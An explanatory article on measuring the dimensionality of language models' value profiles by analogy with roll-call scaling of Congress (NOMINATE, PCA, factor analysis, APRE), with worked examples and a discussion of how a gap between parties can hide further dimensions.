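# How many dimensions are needed to describe a language model's value profile

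## What does it mean for a value profile to have dimensions?

A language model is a program that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the questions people ask it depend on values, such as when a lie is acceptable, how harshly to punish a crime, or how much animals matter. A model's value profile is the pattern of its answers and choices across many such questions. A profile can contain hundreds of answers, and researchers would like a shorter description. Political scientists summarize thousands of recorded votes by placing each legislator on a line from left to right, or on a plane with two axes, most often with a family of methods called NOMINATE. Applying the same idea to language models means claiming that one or two numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of its answers.

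### The table and the line

Every study of this kind starts from a table. Each row is a respondent, such as a legislator, a person in a survey or a language model. Each column is an item, meaning one question, vote or choice that every respondent faces, and each cell holds an answer. For roll calls, the recorded votes of a legislature, *Estimating Ideal Points from Roll-Call Data* (Potthoff, 2018) codes yea as 1 and nay as 0, and omits unanimous votes because they carry no usable information.

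A dimension is a number assigned to each respondent that helps predict its answers to many items at once. In the simplest version,

$$y_{ij} \approx m_j + \lambda_j x_i$$

where $y_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m_j$ is the average answer to that item and $x_i$ is the respondent's position on the dimension. The weight $\lambda_j$ is the item's loading, which ties the item to the dimension. If the researcher first puts answers and positions on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, the loading is simply a correlation, $\lambda_j = \mathrm{corr}(y_j, x)$. A loading near zero means that knowing the position is no help with that item. A second dimension gives every respondent a second position and every item a second loading.

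Researchers estimate the positions from the table, a step called scaling, because they can't observe them directly. In *NOMINATE*, a short history of the method, Poole, one of its two inventors, calls this "unscrambling". The researcher looks for an order of the rows in which every column becomes a solid run of yeas followed by a solid run of nays, or the reverse.

### Five models and five items

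Suppose five models, A to E, each answer five yes-or-no questions. The first four ask whether it is wrong to lie for money (item 1), to lie to spare a friend's feelings (item 2), to lie to keep a party secret (item 3), and to bluff at cards (item 4). Item 5 asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An answer of 1 means yes.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
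| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of minority side | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Errors of the best cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without item 5, we can place the models on a line in the order A, B, C, D, E, with one cut for each lying item. The cut falls between A and B for item 4, between B and C for item 3, and so on. Every model on A's side of the cut answers yes to that item, and the others answer no. The models' positions on this one line and the four cuts predict all 20 answers.

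Item 5 breaks the pattern, since the answers along the line run yes, no, yes, no, yes. Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works In One Dimension* (2001), a note on the website that publishes congressional scalings, gives the procedure for such cases: try every possible cut, in both directions, and count the mistakes. Five models on a line allow ten distinct predictions for an item. For item 5, five of them make two errors and the other five make three, so two errors is the best available. Reordering the models does not help either. There are 60 orders to try, counting mirror images once, and each leaves at least two errors somewhere in the table. (For 50 legislators the number of orders is about $1.5 \times 10^{64}$, which is why real programs start from a good guess and improve it step by step.)

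The line therefore gets 23 of 25 answers right, or 92%. Both errors are on item 5. Guessing "yes" for every model on that item would also produce two errors, so the line does no better there.

Percentages of this kind flatter a scaling whenever most items are lopsided. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, correct for this by comparing the errors on a vote with the size of its losing side, which is the number of errors that a constant guess of the majority answer would make. Summed over all items, the measure is the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE:

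$$\mathrm{APRE} = \frac{\sum_j (\text{minority}_j - \text{errors}_j)}{\sum_j \text{minority}_j}$$

In the example, the minority sides sum to 8 and the line makes 2 errors, so APRE is $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$. For item 5 alone, it is $(2-2)/2 = 0$. Always guessing the majority scores 17 of 25, or 68%, without any scaling.

The gap between the two measures can be much wider in real data. In *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011) scale the US Senate of 1967–68 and correctly classify 80.45% of its votes with one dimension and 84.28% with two. The APRE values are 0.349 and 0.476. These figures imply that guessing the majority on each vote already gets about 70% right, so the single dimension removes only about a third of the remaining errors.

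A second dimension is enough to classify all 25 answers in the example correctly, which gives an APRE of 1. The first coordinate is the number of yes answers to the lying items, from 4 for A down to 0 for E. The second is +1 for A, C and E and −1 for B and D. Each item's cut is now a straight line on a plane. Vertical lines still separate the yes and no answers to the lying items, and a horizontal line through zero separates those to item 5.

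This is less impressive than it looks, because the second dimension uses five new numbers to remove two errors, and those numbers only restate the column for item 5. Adding a dimension for each item that fits badly will eventually produce a perfect fit, since five respondents can differ from their average in at most four independent directions. The second dimension would begin to be justified if it also described other items, for example if questions about zoos, leather and animal testing also divided A, C and E from B and D.

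### Three ways to compute the positions

Counting errors over cuts is the most transparent method. Three others appear more often in the literature.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of items on which respondents differ most. Each respondent's score is

$$t_i = \sum_j g_j\,(y_{ij} - m_j)$$

and the method picks the weights $g_j$ that make the variance of the scores as large as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The next component does the same under the condition that its scores have no correlation with the first. For the five models, the first component has weights of 0.37, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.37 on the lying items and exactly 0 on item 5. It places the models at 0.97, 0.60, 0, −0.60 and −0.97, which is the order A to E again. It captures 50% of the variation in the table. The second component captures 30% and consists mostly of item 5, with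 a weight of 0.87.

These percentages have a different meaning from the earlier ones. In a PCA of the four lying items alone, the first component captures only 65% of the variation, even though a single line predicts every answer. The answers switch abruptly between yes and no at a cutoff on the line, and a weighted sum fits such jumps poorly. The remaining 35% therefore does not indicate additional dimensions in this case.

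Potthoff applies PCA to a small table of real data covering 14 members of the US House and eight votes from 2006. The first component accounts for 36.5% of the variation and gives the most weight to a vote about tax cuts. The second accounts for 27.4% and gives the most weight to a vote about the Iraq war. Potthoff picked the members and votes to produce a strong second dimension, so the results are weak evidence about Congress, but they show how much the choice of rows and columns can affect the results of PCA.

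Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items. It assumes that a few unobserved variables, the factors, produce whatever the items have in common, and that the rest of each item is its own noise:

$$y_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}x_{i1} + \dots + \lambda_{jC}x_{iC} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

with answers on a standard scale and $C$ factors. The share of an item's variance that the factors leave unexplained is its uniqueness. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, use this model with language models as the respondents and test scores as the items. They prefer it to PCA because PCA mixes shared and item-specific variation, so that one odd item with a large spread can dominate a component. Item 5 behaves in just this way above: PCA builds a second component around it, whereas a one-factor model would leave it in the noise term. The choice matters less when a single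 factor really does underlie a long list of items. Potthoff cites a proof that the first principal component and the factor then converge as the list grows. With two or more factors the results generally differ.

The ideal-point model is the one made for yes/no data. In its spatial form each vote offers two outcomes, each located somewhere on the line, and a legislator tends to choose the nearer one. The legislator's own location, the spot he or she is assumed to like best, is the ideal point. Potthoff writes the one-dimensional version as

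$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_j x_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that respondent $i$ answers yes to item $j$. The cut sits at $-a_j/b_j$, where the probability is one half. A large $b_j$ gives a sharp cut like those in the example, and a small one gives an item on which position hardly matters. The model implies, as *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) points out, that two lawmakers with the same position have the same probability of supporting each bill.

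Educational testing uses the same equation, with pupils in place of legislators and exam questions in place of bills. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) uses its testing name, the two-parameter logistic model. *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation* (Jackman, 2001) links the equation to factor analysis by treating the slopes $b_j$ as loadings, so a researcher can tell what a dimension is about from the items with large slopes. For a language model, an "ideal point" is a fitted position and need not imply that the model likes anything. The equation works equally well whatever produces the answers.

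### Turning the axes

In two dimensions, the right-hand side of the ideal-point equation becomes $a_j + b_{j1}x_{i1} + b_{j2}x_{i2}$. If we rotate all the respondents and cutting lines through the same angle, this sum stays the same for every respondent and item, and so do the predictions. In the example, a 45-degree rotation moves model A from (4, 1) to about (2.1, 3.5). The rule for item 5 changes from "yes if the second number is positive" to "yes if the second number is larger than the first", and all 25 predicted answers are still right. But each axis now mixes lying and meat instead of standing for one of them.

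Poole and Rosenthal found that the axes of their own map of Congress can be read in more than one way. The axes can represent economic policy and a regional or social division. Rotated by about 45 degrees, they represent liberal against conservative and loyalty to one party against loyalty to the other. Poole and Rosenthal regard both readings as informative. Even without such rotations, Jackman counts eight versions of the same two-dimensional solution, because each axis can point either way and the two can be swapped. PCA returns a single set of axes, apart from which way each one points, but only because its rule is to take the direction of largest variance first. Every other orientation of the axes fits the data equally well.

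Rotation changes the individual axes but not the number of dimensions. A study can therefore have good evidence that two dimensions separate its models but no evidence for the particular pair it reports. This matters a good deal once researchers name the axes.

### Three different counts

People who ask how many dimensions a model's values have may be asking any of three things.

They may want to know how many dimensions separate models from one another. The table above addresses that question, with one row per model.

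They may instead want to know how many dimensions describe the way a single model's answers shift between contexts, roles or prompts. This requires a different table, in which every row comes from the same model. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, build one with prompts along one side and possible responses along the other, and fill it with the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next piece of text. They find that such tables have low approximate rank, meaning that combinations of a small number of patterns come close to reproducing them. This finding describes variation within one model and doesn't show how many dimensions are needed to distinguish that model from others. For example, five models whose answers never changed between contexts would show no internal variation,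 but it could still take two dimensions to tell them apart.

Researchers can easily merge the two tables by accident, because they often run each model many times. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has 375 rows per item in each half of its data, from 15 runs of each of 25 models. Repeated runs of one model are not independent respondents, so the study weights each row by 1/15 and treats the sample size as 25.

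Finally, they may mean the number of values a model has, which neither table shows. Respondents can hold many separate views that line up on one dimension because the views come in bundles. Poole and colleagues write that an American legislator who favours a higher minimum wage is also likely to favour affirmative action and lower defence spending, a pattern political scientists call constraint. In Poole's account of the underlying theory, a few basic dimensions generate all the specific issues, so members of a Congress that fits on one line still have positions on hundreds of subjects. Likewise, if the four lying items had instead been unrelated questions about taxes, privacy, euthanasia and zoos, the same answers would still fit the same single line.

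The number of values can also exceed the number of dimensions because a method based on differences between models misses any value they all share. If all five models agreed that torture is wrong, that column would contain only ones and add no dimension, however firmly the models held to the answer.

### Whose dimensions?

The number of dimensions needed to separate models therefore depends on both the set of models and the set of items. In the example, one dimension is enough if we remove item 5. One is also enough if we keep item 5 but remove models B and D, because A, C and E, whose answers haven't changed, all agree on that item. A single model that answers each item once has no dimension count of its own, because with only one row of answers there are no differences to explain and no correlations to compute.

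Studies of language models' abilities, rather than their values, show how widely the number of factors can vary. Maimon and colleagues scored 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models, tests and rules for when to stop adding factors. The second study was unlikely to find more than one factor because all ten of its benchmarks aim at general ability.

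The number of dimensions a questionnaire measures can depend on who answers it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 language models questionnaires written for people and tested whether the subscales, which are meant to measure different traits, could be distinguished in the answers. On average, 67% of subscale pairs were statistically indistinguishable in a model's answers, compared with 4 of 12 pairs in the human data.

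The number of dimensions also depends on the method, even when the table stays the same. In *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011) report that votes in the US Congress came out as one- or two-dimensional under NOMINATE, while a factor analysis by the economists James Heckman and James Snyder usually needed at least five dimensions to explain them.

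## When do one or two dimensions capture how legislators vote?

The claim that one or two dimensions are enough to describe voting in Congress comes mainly from Poole and Rosenthal. It rests on NOMINATE (nominal three-step estimation), a method they developed in the early 1980s. The method assumes a model of how legislators choose between yea and nay, then looks for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable.

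### How NOMINATE works

NOMINATE starts from the spatial picture introduced earlier, with an ideal point for each legislator and a yea point and a nay point for each roll call. Poole and colleagues write the utility that legislator $i$ gets from the yea outcome of roll call $j$ as

$$u_{ijy} = \beta \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2\, d_{ijyk}^2\right)$$

where $d_{ijyk}$ is the distance between the legislator and the yea point along dimension $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that dimension, and $\beta$ sets how strongly position governs the vote relative to chance. The nay outcome has the same formula with its own distances.

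A legislator's utility falls with distance from their ideal point along a bell-shaped curve, which is flat near the ideal point, steep further out and flat again far away. Poole and Rosenthal chose this shape because people may care little about differences between outcomes that are all far from what they want. In their example, the liberal senator Ted Kennedy might see little difference between a proposal at John Warner's position and one at Jesse Helms's, further to the right, while Helms might see a very large difference.

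If distance were all that mattered, every legislator would vote for the nearer outcome. NOMINATE adds a random error to each utility, to stand for everything the positions leave out. With the error distribution that Poole and Rosenthal use, the probability of a yea is

$$P_{ij}(\text{yea}) = \frac{e^{u_{ijy}}}{e^{u_{ijy}} + e^{u_{ijn}}}$$

Suppose the yea point is at 0.2 on a line, the nay point is at 0.8, and the parameters have the program's starting values of $\beta = 15$ and $w = 0.5$. A legislator at the midpoint, 0.5, votes yea with probability 50%. The probability is 75% for a legislator at 0, 88% at −0.5 and 93% at −1. Most votes that go against the model's prediction should therefore come from legislators near the midpoint, as they do in the Senate votes that Poole and Rosenthal plot.

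The method also needs some voting error to locate the two outcomes of a vote. If every legislator always chose the nearer outcome, outcomes at 0.4 and 0.6 would produce the same votes as outcomes at 0.2 and 0.8. The votes would reveal the cut between the outcomes, at 0.5, but not the outcomes themselves, as Poole and Rosenthal (1983) noted in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*.

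The program has to estimate all of these quantities from the votes. It begins with an agreement score for each pair of legislators, the percentage of votes on which they took the same side, and turns the scores into a rough map. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Hold the legislators still and find the yea and nay points that best account for each roll call.
2. Hold the roll calls still and find the best position for each legislator.
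3. Hold both still and adjust $\beta$ or, for the second and later dimensions, the weight $w_k$.

The search stops when its estimates correlate at 0.99 or better with those from the previous round. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, compare it to looking for the highest point of a bumpy field by always taking the step that gains the most height. A search like this can end up on a lower hill. To check for this, Poole and Rosenthal replaced the agreement scores with random coordinates ten times for one House and one Senate, and the final maps were virtually identical. The rough-map stage was still essential, because the main program did very poorly when it started directly from random positions.

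### The votes it leaves out

NOMINATE drops any roll call on which less than 2.5% of those voting took the minority side. With all 100 senators voting, it drops a 98–2 vote but keeps a 97–3 vote. According to Poole and colleagues, a 10% cutoff would lose the votes that separate extremists from moderates, since a lopsided vote often isolates a few members at one end. A 1% cutoff would include near-unanimous votes that contain little information about anyone's position. The 2.5% figure is a rule of thumb that Poole and Rosenthal chose after experiments with the Senate of 1979–80. They did not explore alternatives for the full history because computer time was scarce.

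The rule removes about a tenth of roll calls. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Common Space DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, could scale 92,182 of the 102,806 that Congress held between 1789 and 2014. The excluded votes can be important. The Senate rejected Robert Bork for the Supreme Court but unanimously confirmed Antonin Scalia, whom Poole and Rosenthal call perhaps equally conservative, and only the Bork vote can affect the map. Congress also settles much of its business by voice vote or unanimous consent, which leaves no roll call. The resulting dimensions therefore describe only how legislators differ on contested roll calls.

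### One and a half dimensions

Poole and Rosenthal's 1990 study covers 1789 to 1985. Its two-dimensional model with fixed legislator positions uses 303,882 parameters to describe about 10.4 million individual votes, roughly 34 votes per parameter. The results below come from their preferred version, which lets legislators' positions change along a straight line over their careers. The APRE values are calculated from the percentages in the table.

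| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Correct with one dimension | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Correct with two dimensions | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Approximate APRE, one dimension | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Approximate APRE, two dimensions | 0.57 | 0.55 |

One dimension removes about half of the errors made by guessing that every legislator votes with the majority. Two dimensions still classify nearly 84% of legislators' choices correctly in both chambers when the minority had at least 40% of the vote, so lopsided votes do not explain the accuracy. A third dimension raises the Senate figure by one percentage point and requires 77,479 more parameters.

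Poole and Rosenthal speak of "one and a half" dimensions because the second helps significantly in some Congresses but is clearly weaker than the first. Used alone, the first dimension classifies 84.3% of House votes correctly on average and the second 70.8%, compared with 66.7% for guessing the majority, and the first did better in all 99 Houses. In the later scaling by Carroll and colleagues, a step along the second dimension counts for only 0.41 of an equal step along the first when the program computes distances. With two dimensions and data up to 2014, that scaling classifies 87.2% of votes correctly and has an aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) of 0.62.

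Kenneth Koford objected that a single line would do fairly well even if Congress had several dimensions, because it has some success with any vote that isn't exactly perpendicular to it. Poole and Rosenthal tested this with a calculation. If legislators and votes were spread evenly over two equally important dimensions, and nobody made errors, one line would classify 78.9% of votes correctly. This is uncomfortably close to the 80% or so that they observed. But their two-dimensional model itself misses 16.5% of votes, so the comparison has to allow for error:

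$$83.5\% \times 0.789 + 16.5\% \times 0.211 \approx 69.4\%$$

The second term covers votes that the two-dimensional model gets wrong but the one-dimensional model happens to get right. The observed figure is over ten points higher than 69.4%, so the two dimensions can't be equally important in that sense. The argument assumes that legislators are evenly spread, which wouldn't hold if they formed two tightly grouped parties.

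Poole and Rosenthal also fitted many more dimensions to three Houses and plotted the gains up to the 21st. In 1981–82, one dimension classified 84.1% of votes correctly and the second added very little. In 1957–58, one dimension classified 78.0%, and only the second made a clear further difference. The House of 1851–52, one of the worst-fitting in the whole series, started at 70.2% and showed signs of up to four dimensions, but four still classified only 78%. They conclude that voting in Congress either fits a few dimensions or is "spatially chaotic". Three Houses are a small sample for such a general claim, but the 1851–52 result is useful because it shows a case where adding dimensions did not produce a good fit.

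### Race and the second dimension

The second dimension mattered most from about 1940 to 1970, mainly because of civil rights. Everson and colleagues give the example of a Southern Democrat who supported the New Deal's economic program and opposed laws against lynching. A single dimension would misplace this legislator on one of the two issues. The Senate's vote to override President Truman's veto of the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, divided senators almost purely along the first dimension. Its final vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 split South from North, which is almost purely a second-dimension division.

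The second dimension's effect is clearest when we compute the proportional reduction in error for one subject at a time. On ten civil-liberties votes in the House of 1959–60, the reduction was 0.21 with one dimension and 0.71 with two. On civil-rights votes, the second dimension added at least 0.10 in every House from 1941 to 1972 that held enough such votes. By the mid-1960s, Southern Democrats had moved so far from their Northern colleagues that Poole and Rosenthal describe "a virtual three party system". Later, as large numbers of Black voters registered in the South, Southern Democrats came to vote more like the rest of their party, mainly because new members were elected, since individual legislators moved little.

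Slavery had followed a different course, moving from the second dimension to neither and then to the first in under twenty years. From the late 1830s to 1846, votes on slavery needed a second dimension to fit the map. Between 1847 and 1852 they fitted badly even with two. From 1853–54 onward they lined up exceptionally well on the first dimension, as the Whig party collapsed and the Republicans replaced it. The number of dimensions needed depended on how legislators' positions on slavery lined up with their other positions, not on the subject itself. Voteview's *About the project* describes the second dimension as a changing set of divisions within the parties, over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues.

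### The Senate from 1945 to 2010

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, ran NOMINATE separately on each US Senate from 1945 to 2010 and plotted the APRE for different numbers of dimensions. A second dimension raises the APRE modestly in the earlier decades, which include the Senate of 1967–68 discussed above. This gain shrinks as the APRE for one dimension climbs, and it disappears in the most recent of these Senates. Third and fourth dimensions add little throughout.

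Carroll and colleagues report the same trend for Congress as a whole, with the APRE rising rapidly from the 1970s to about 0.85. They attribute the rise to the fact that most roll calls now set all of one party and the nearest wing of the other against the rest of that other party. A single cut on a line can reproduce any such division. Voteview Blog's *The Collapse of the Voting Structure* (2017) reports that the shares of House votes classified correctly with one, two and ten dimensions converged over the preceding 20 years, which happened in no other period of American history. Aldrich and colleagues dispute that legislators' preferences have become simpler, since polarized parties can produce the same trends without such a change.

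### Why a few positions predict the rest

The usual explanation for these results is constraint, the bundling of views mentioned earlier. The political scientist Philip Converse, who introduced the idea in 1964, defined constraint at a given moment as the success we would have in predicting a person's other attitudes from one we already know (quoted in Coppock and Green 2022). The bundled views may have no obvious logical connection. According to Poole and Rosenthal, a politician's support for a higher minimum wage in the 1980s was a fairly reliable predictor of even his or her view on aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

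Constraint, the correlation between positions on different issues, reduces the number of dimensions needed to describe legislators. Suppose each legislator has a position on taxes and another on defense, both standardized, with a positive correlation of $\rho$ between them. The best single line through this plane captures a share of $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation. With a correlation of 0.9, it captures 95%, so a second dimension adds little. With a correlation of 0.2, it captures 60%, and leaving out the second dimension loses the other 40%.

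Poole and Rosenthal looked for this overlap in the House of 1977–78, which held 1,540 roll calls. The political scientist Aage Clausen had argued that different policy areas formed separate dimensions, so Poole and Rosenthal sorted the votes into four groups and scaled each group separately. They then compared the distances between pairs of legislators across the four maps. The correlations among economic management, social welfare and a mixed group of remaining votes were about 0.9. Foreign and defense policy correlated with the other three at 0.72 to 0.80. Foreign policy votes therefore differed somewhat from the rest, but much less than they would have if they formed a separate dimension.

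Constraint is a property of the respondents, so it can vary between groups who answer similar questions. Converse found only weak correlations between ordinary Americans' answers on different policy topics, so other populations may not be as constrained as Congress. Saying that legislators' positions are constrained restates the fact that one position predicts another, but doesn't explain why. Poole and Rosenthal mention several possible causes, including party loyalty, deals across issues and the value of a predictable reputation with voters. Their model doesn't distinguish between these causes, and they acknowledge that it cannot explain how a new issue comes to line up with the existing dimensions.

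### The conditions for success

Historically, stable parties seem to be the most important condition for one or two dimensions to describe voting well. The two periods of poor fit, 1815–25 and the early 1850s, coincide with the collapse of the Federalists and of the Whigs. Poole and Rosenthal measure fit by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the votes cast, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. In the House of 1821–22, a one-dimensional model fitted to that House alone reached only 0.564, while every House since 1853–54 has been at 0.64 or above. Aldrich and colleagues cite similar evidence from state legislatures without strong two-party systems and from the Confederate Congress, which lacked strong parties and where the low-dimensional structure disappeared.

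Legislators' positions on one issue must also predict their positions on others. In the 1950s, positions on civil rights did not follow positions on economic issues, but a second dimension could capture them because many legislators split along the same regional line. By the 1970s, votes on agriculture fitted neither dimension well, and in the House of 1977–78 even two dimensions removed only 37% of the errors in predicting them. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that votes on policies that redistribute money between particular places are generally hard for a spatial model to capture.

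Legislators also need a shared agenda, meaning that they face the same votes or are connected by colleagues who do. Poole and colleagues point out that NOMINATE can't put the first Senate and the 109th on one map from their votes alone, because no senator served in both. It can if the Senates in between are included, because overlapping careers then link the two. Carroll and colleagues could place the House and Senate together only because 650 people had served in both. A shared agenda can still be broad. Poole and Rosenthal found that the model fitted better when a Congress's votes were spread more widely over policy areas. They attribute this to the worst-fitting years coming early, when government did less.

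Finally, there must be enough contested votes. Poole and Rosenthal exclude legislators with fewer than 25 votes. To test how precisely the remaining legislators are placed, they drew 50 random samples of 1,311 roll calls, with replacement, from the 1,311 held in the Senate of 1975–76, and estimated the senators' positions from each sample. The largest standard error for any senator was 0.051 on a scale of length 2. In simulations with 101 senators, 420 roll calls and a realistic amount of error, the votes NOMINATE predicted matched the votes that the true positions would produce without error 96% of the time in one dimension and 94% in two. Few legislators outside a national parliament cast this many recorded votes.

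### The case for a short summary

The best argument for using one or two dimensions is that legislators' positions on them predict votes that were not used to estimate those positions. Poole and Rosenthal placed senators by their 1985 votes and used the placements to predict the 1987 vote on the Bork nomination. Once Arlen Specter, a moderate Republican, had announced his opposition and the more conservative Charles Grassley his support, the line between opponents and supporters had to fall between them. The model forecast a 59–41 vote against Bork. The result was 58–42, and the model was right about 93 of the 100 senators. Party labels alone would have predicted most of these votes too, so a better test is the order in which senators announced how they would vote. On the Judiciary Committee, the five most liberal and five most conservative members announced first, and the four in between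 came last. The model could predict which senators would vote together, but it needed the two announcements to locate the dividing line because it could not predict how controversial Bork would be.

Legislators' positions are also stable over time. When Poole and Rosenthal scaled every Congress separately, the positions of House members who served in consecutive Congresses correlated at 0.95 on average for 1945–78, and still at 0.89 four Congresses later. For 1789–1860 the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. A method that was fitting noise would not give such consistent results. NOMINATE also does not find a good fit in random votes, since simulated votes decided by coin toss gave a geometric mean probability of only 0.507.

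Different scaling methods largely agree on where legislators stand. Everson and colleagues report that scores from rival methods, including Bayesian ones, correlate closely with NOMINATE scores. Aldrich and colleagues, who are critics of the low-dimensional reading, accept that most alternatives give largely identical estimates and fit. Poole and Rosenthal argued in 1983 that some older methods had found too many dimensions because they did not allow for error. These methods looked for sets of votes in perfect order, like the four lying items in the earlier example. A few random errors break one such set into several, and the researcher counts each as a separate dimension. Their argument weakens the older evidence for many dimensions, though it does not by itself explain the higher count from Heckman and Snyder's factor analysis. Because all these methods use the same roll calls, their agreement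 can't show whether legislators would show the same positions in other kinds of behavior.

*Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) combines NOMINATE scores, which come from roll-call votes, with estimates from campaign donations and from the policy platforms on candidates' websites. It covers 5,389 House candidacies between 2016 and 2024. The method measures the distance between each pair of candidates in every source, then finds the one set of positions that best preserves these distances. The three sources agree strongly when the two parties are pooled, and the combined scores separate almost all Democrats from almost all Republicans. The agreement is much weaker within a party. Among Democrats, for example, the correlation between the donation scores and NOMINATE is 0.017.

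The main left-right division therefore appears in what candidates say and who funds them as well as in how they vote, which is good evidence that it isn't an artifact of roll calls. Finer differences within a party depend heavily on the data source. Meisels and colleagues also let the researcher choose the number of dimensions before the analysis starts, typically one or two, so their result supports the first dimension but doesn't test how many others exist.

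## When does a low-dimensional account of voting fail or mislead?

Critics of the low-dimensional account mostly accept that one or two dimensions predict congressional votes well, but they dispute what this means. A single dimension can predict most votes because legislators' views on different subjects are correlated, or because two parties stand so far apart on a few subjects that all other disagreements look small. Researchers can't easily tell which explanation is right from real roll calls, because nobody knows the true number of dimensions behind them. Aldrich and colleagues therefore simulated legislatures in which they chose the true number.

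### Simulated Senates

Each simulated Senate had 101 members and 525 roll calls, the average for the real Senate between 1945 and 2010. The true number of dimensions was 15, 20, or any number from 1 to 10. Each dimension stood for a separate area of policy, such as crime or national security. Members' positions on each dimension followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a member's position in one area was independent of their position in any other.

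The researchers then split the members into parties of 51 and 50 and moved the party averages a distance $D$ apart on one to four of the dimensions. They varied $D$ from 0 to 7. On all the other dimensions the parties had the same average.

Each simulated vote was between a status quo and a proposal, both drawn at random from a sphere in the policy space, and members tended to vote for the nearer one. Members had no leaders, no party pressure and no control over the agenda, so party could have an effect only through members' positions. The simulations used NOMINATE's assumptions except for its bell-shaped utility formula, which made too many votes almost random. There were 3,600 simulations, which works out to one for each combination of settings.

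Aldrich and colleagues scaled all of these votes with NOMINATE and compared the fit with that of the real Senate, using the APRE for one dimension and the amount each further dimension added. With no gap between the parties, the simulations resembled the real Senate only when the true number of dimensions was between one and three. With more dimensions, the APRE for a single dimension dropped quickly. NOMINATE therefore doesn't compress many unrelated dimensions into one when there are no parties.

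But when the parties were further apart, from about $D = 3$, one dimension appeared to be enough whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. Even the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, was about as divided as simulated parties with a $D$ of 3 or 4.

### Why a gap between parties hides dimensions

A short calculation shows where the extra dimensions go. Take two subjects on which the parties differ, and suppose that positions on them are unrelated within each party. When we pool the parties, the correlation between the two subjects is

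$$\rho = \frac{D^2/4}{1 + D^2/4}$$

| Gap between parties, $D$ | Correlation within each party | Correlation with parties pooled | Variation captured by one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.69 | 85% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.90 | 95% |

The last column uses the formula $(1+\rho)/2$ from the discussion of constraint. At $D = 6$ the pooled data look strongly constrained, but knowing one Democrat's view on taxes would not help us predict how that Democrat differs from other Democrats on defense. Poole and Rosenthal computed their correlations of about 0.9 between policy areas in the House of 1977–78 from both parties together, so a party gap could account for part of them.

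Subjects on which the parties don't differ also disappear because each accounts for little variation compared with the party divide. If the party averages differ by $D$ on each of $k$ dimensions, the variance of members' positions is $1 + kD^2/4$ along the line joining the averages and 1 in every other direction. With 15 dimensions, $D = 3$ and $k = 4$, the variance along the party line is 10. A researcher who adds dimensions one at a time would find one large gain followed by many small ones and would probably stop early, even though the other 14 directions together contain 58% of the variation.

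With $k = 1$ the party direction has a variance of only 3.25, so a single dimension should fit much worse. The simulations showed this too, as a single dimension fitted far less well than usual when the parties differed on only one subject.

The strength of the effect also depends on how the votes are simulated. A proposal can differ from the status quo on all 15 dimensions, so nearly every vote involves something that divides the parties. If each vote concerned only one dimension and the parties differed on four of the 15, party would not help predict votes on the other 11, and a one-dimensional model would fit badly. Aldrich and colleagues considered limiting each vote to one dimension, as committees might do in practice, but decided against it because a restricted agenda biases the estimates in its own way. Real bills probably fall between these two cases. The simulations therefore show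 that a party gap can hide many dimensions, but not how many it hides in Congress.

### Scaling each party separately

If the gap between parties causes the problem, scaling each party's votes separately should help. Aldrich and colleagues scaled the simulated votes again this way, leaving out those on which the party was unanimous or nearly so. The size of the gap now made almost no difference to the fit, and a few dimensions were enough only when the true number was small. With four true dimensions and a large gap, however, the fourth still looked slightly less useful than it was.

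They then did the same for the real Senate from 1945 to 2010. With all senators together, one dimension fits increasingly well over time. Neither party shows this trend on its own, and if anything the number of dimensions within each party has risen slightly in recent years. The record since 1960 looks more like a simulation with five dimensions and a growing party gap than like one with a single dimension, although they only compared graphs and did not run a formal test.

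Leaving out party-line votes could have produced this result by changing the sample. The researchers checked this by scaling the whole Senate using only the votes kept in the party analyses, and they report nearly identical results.

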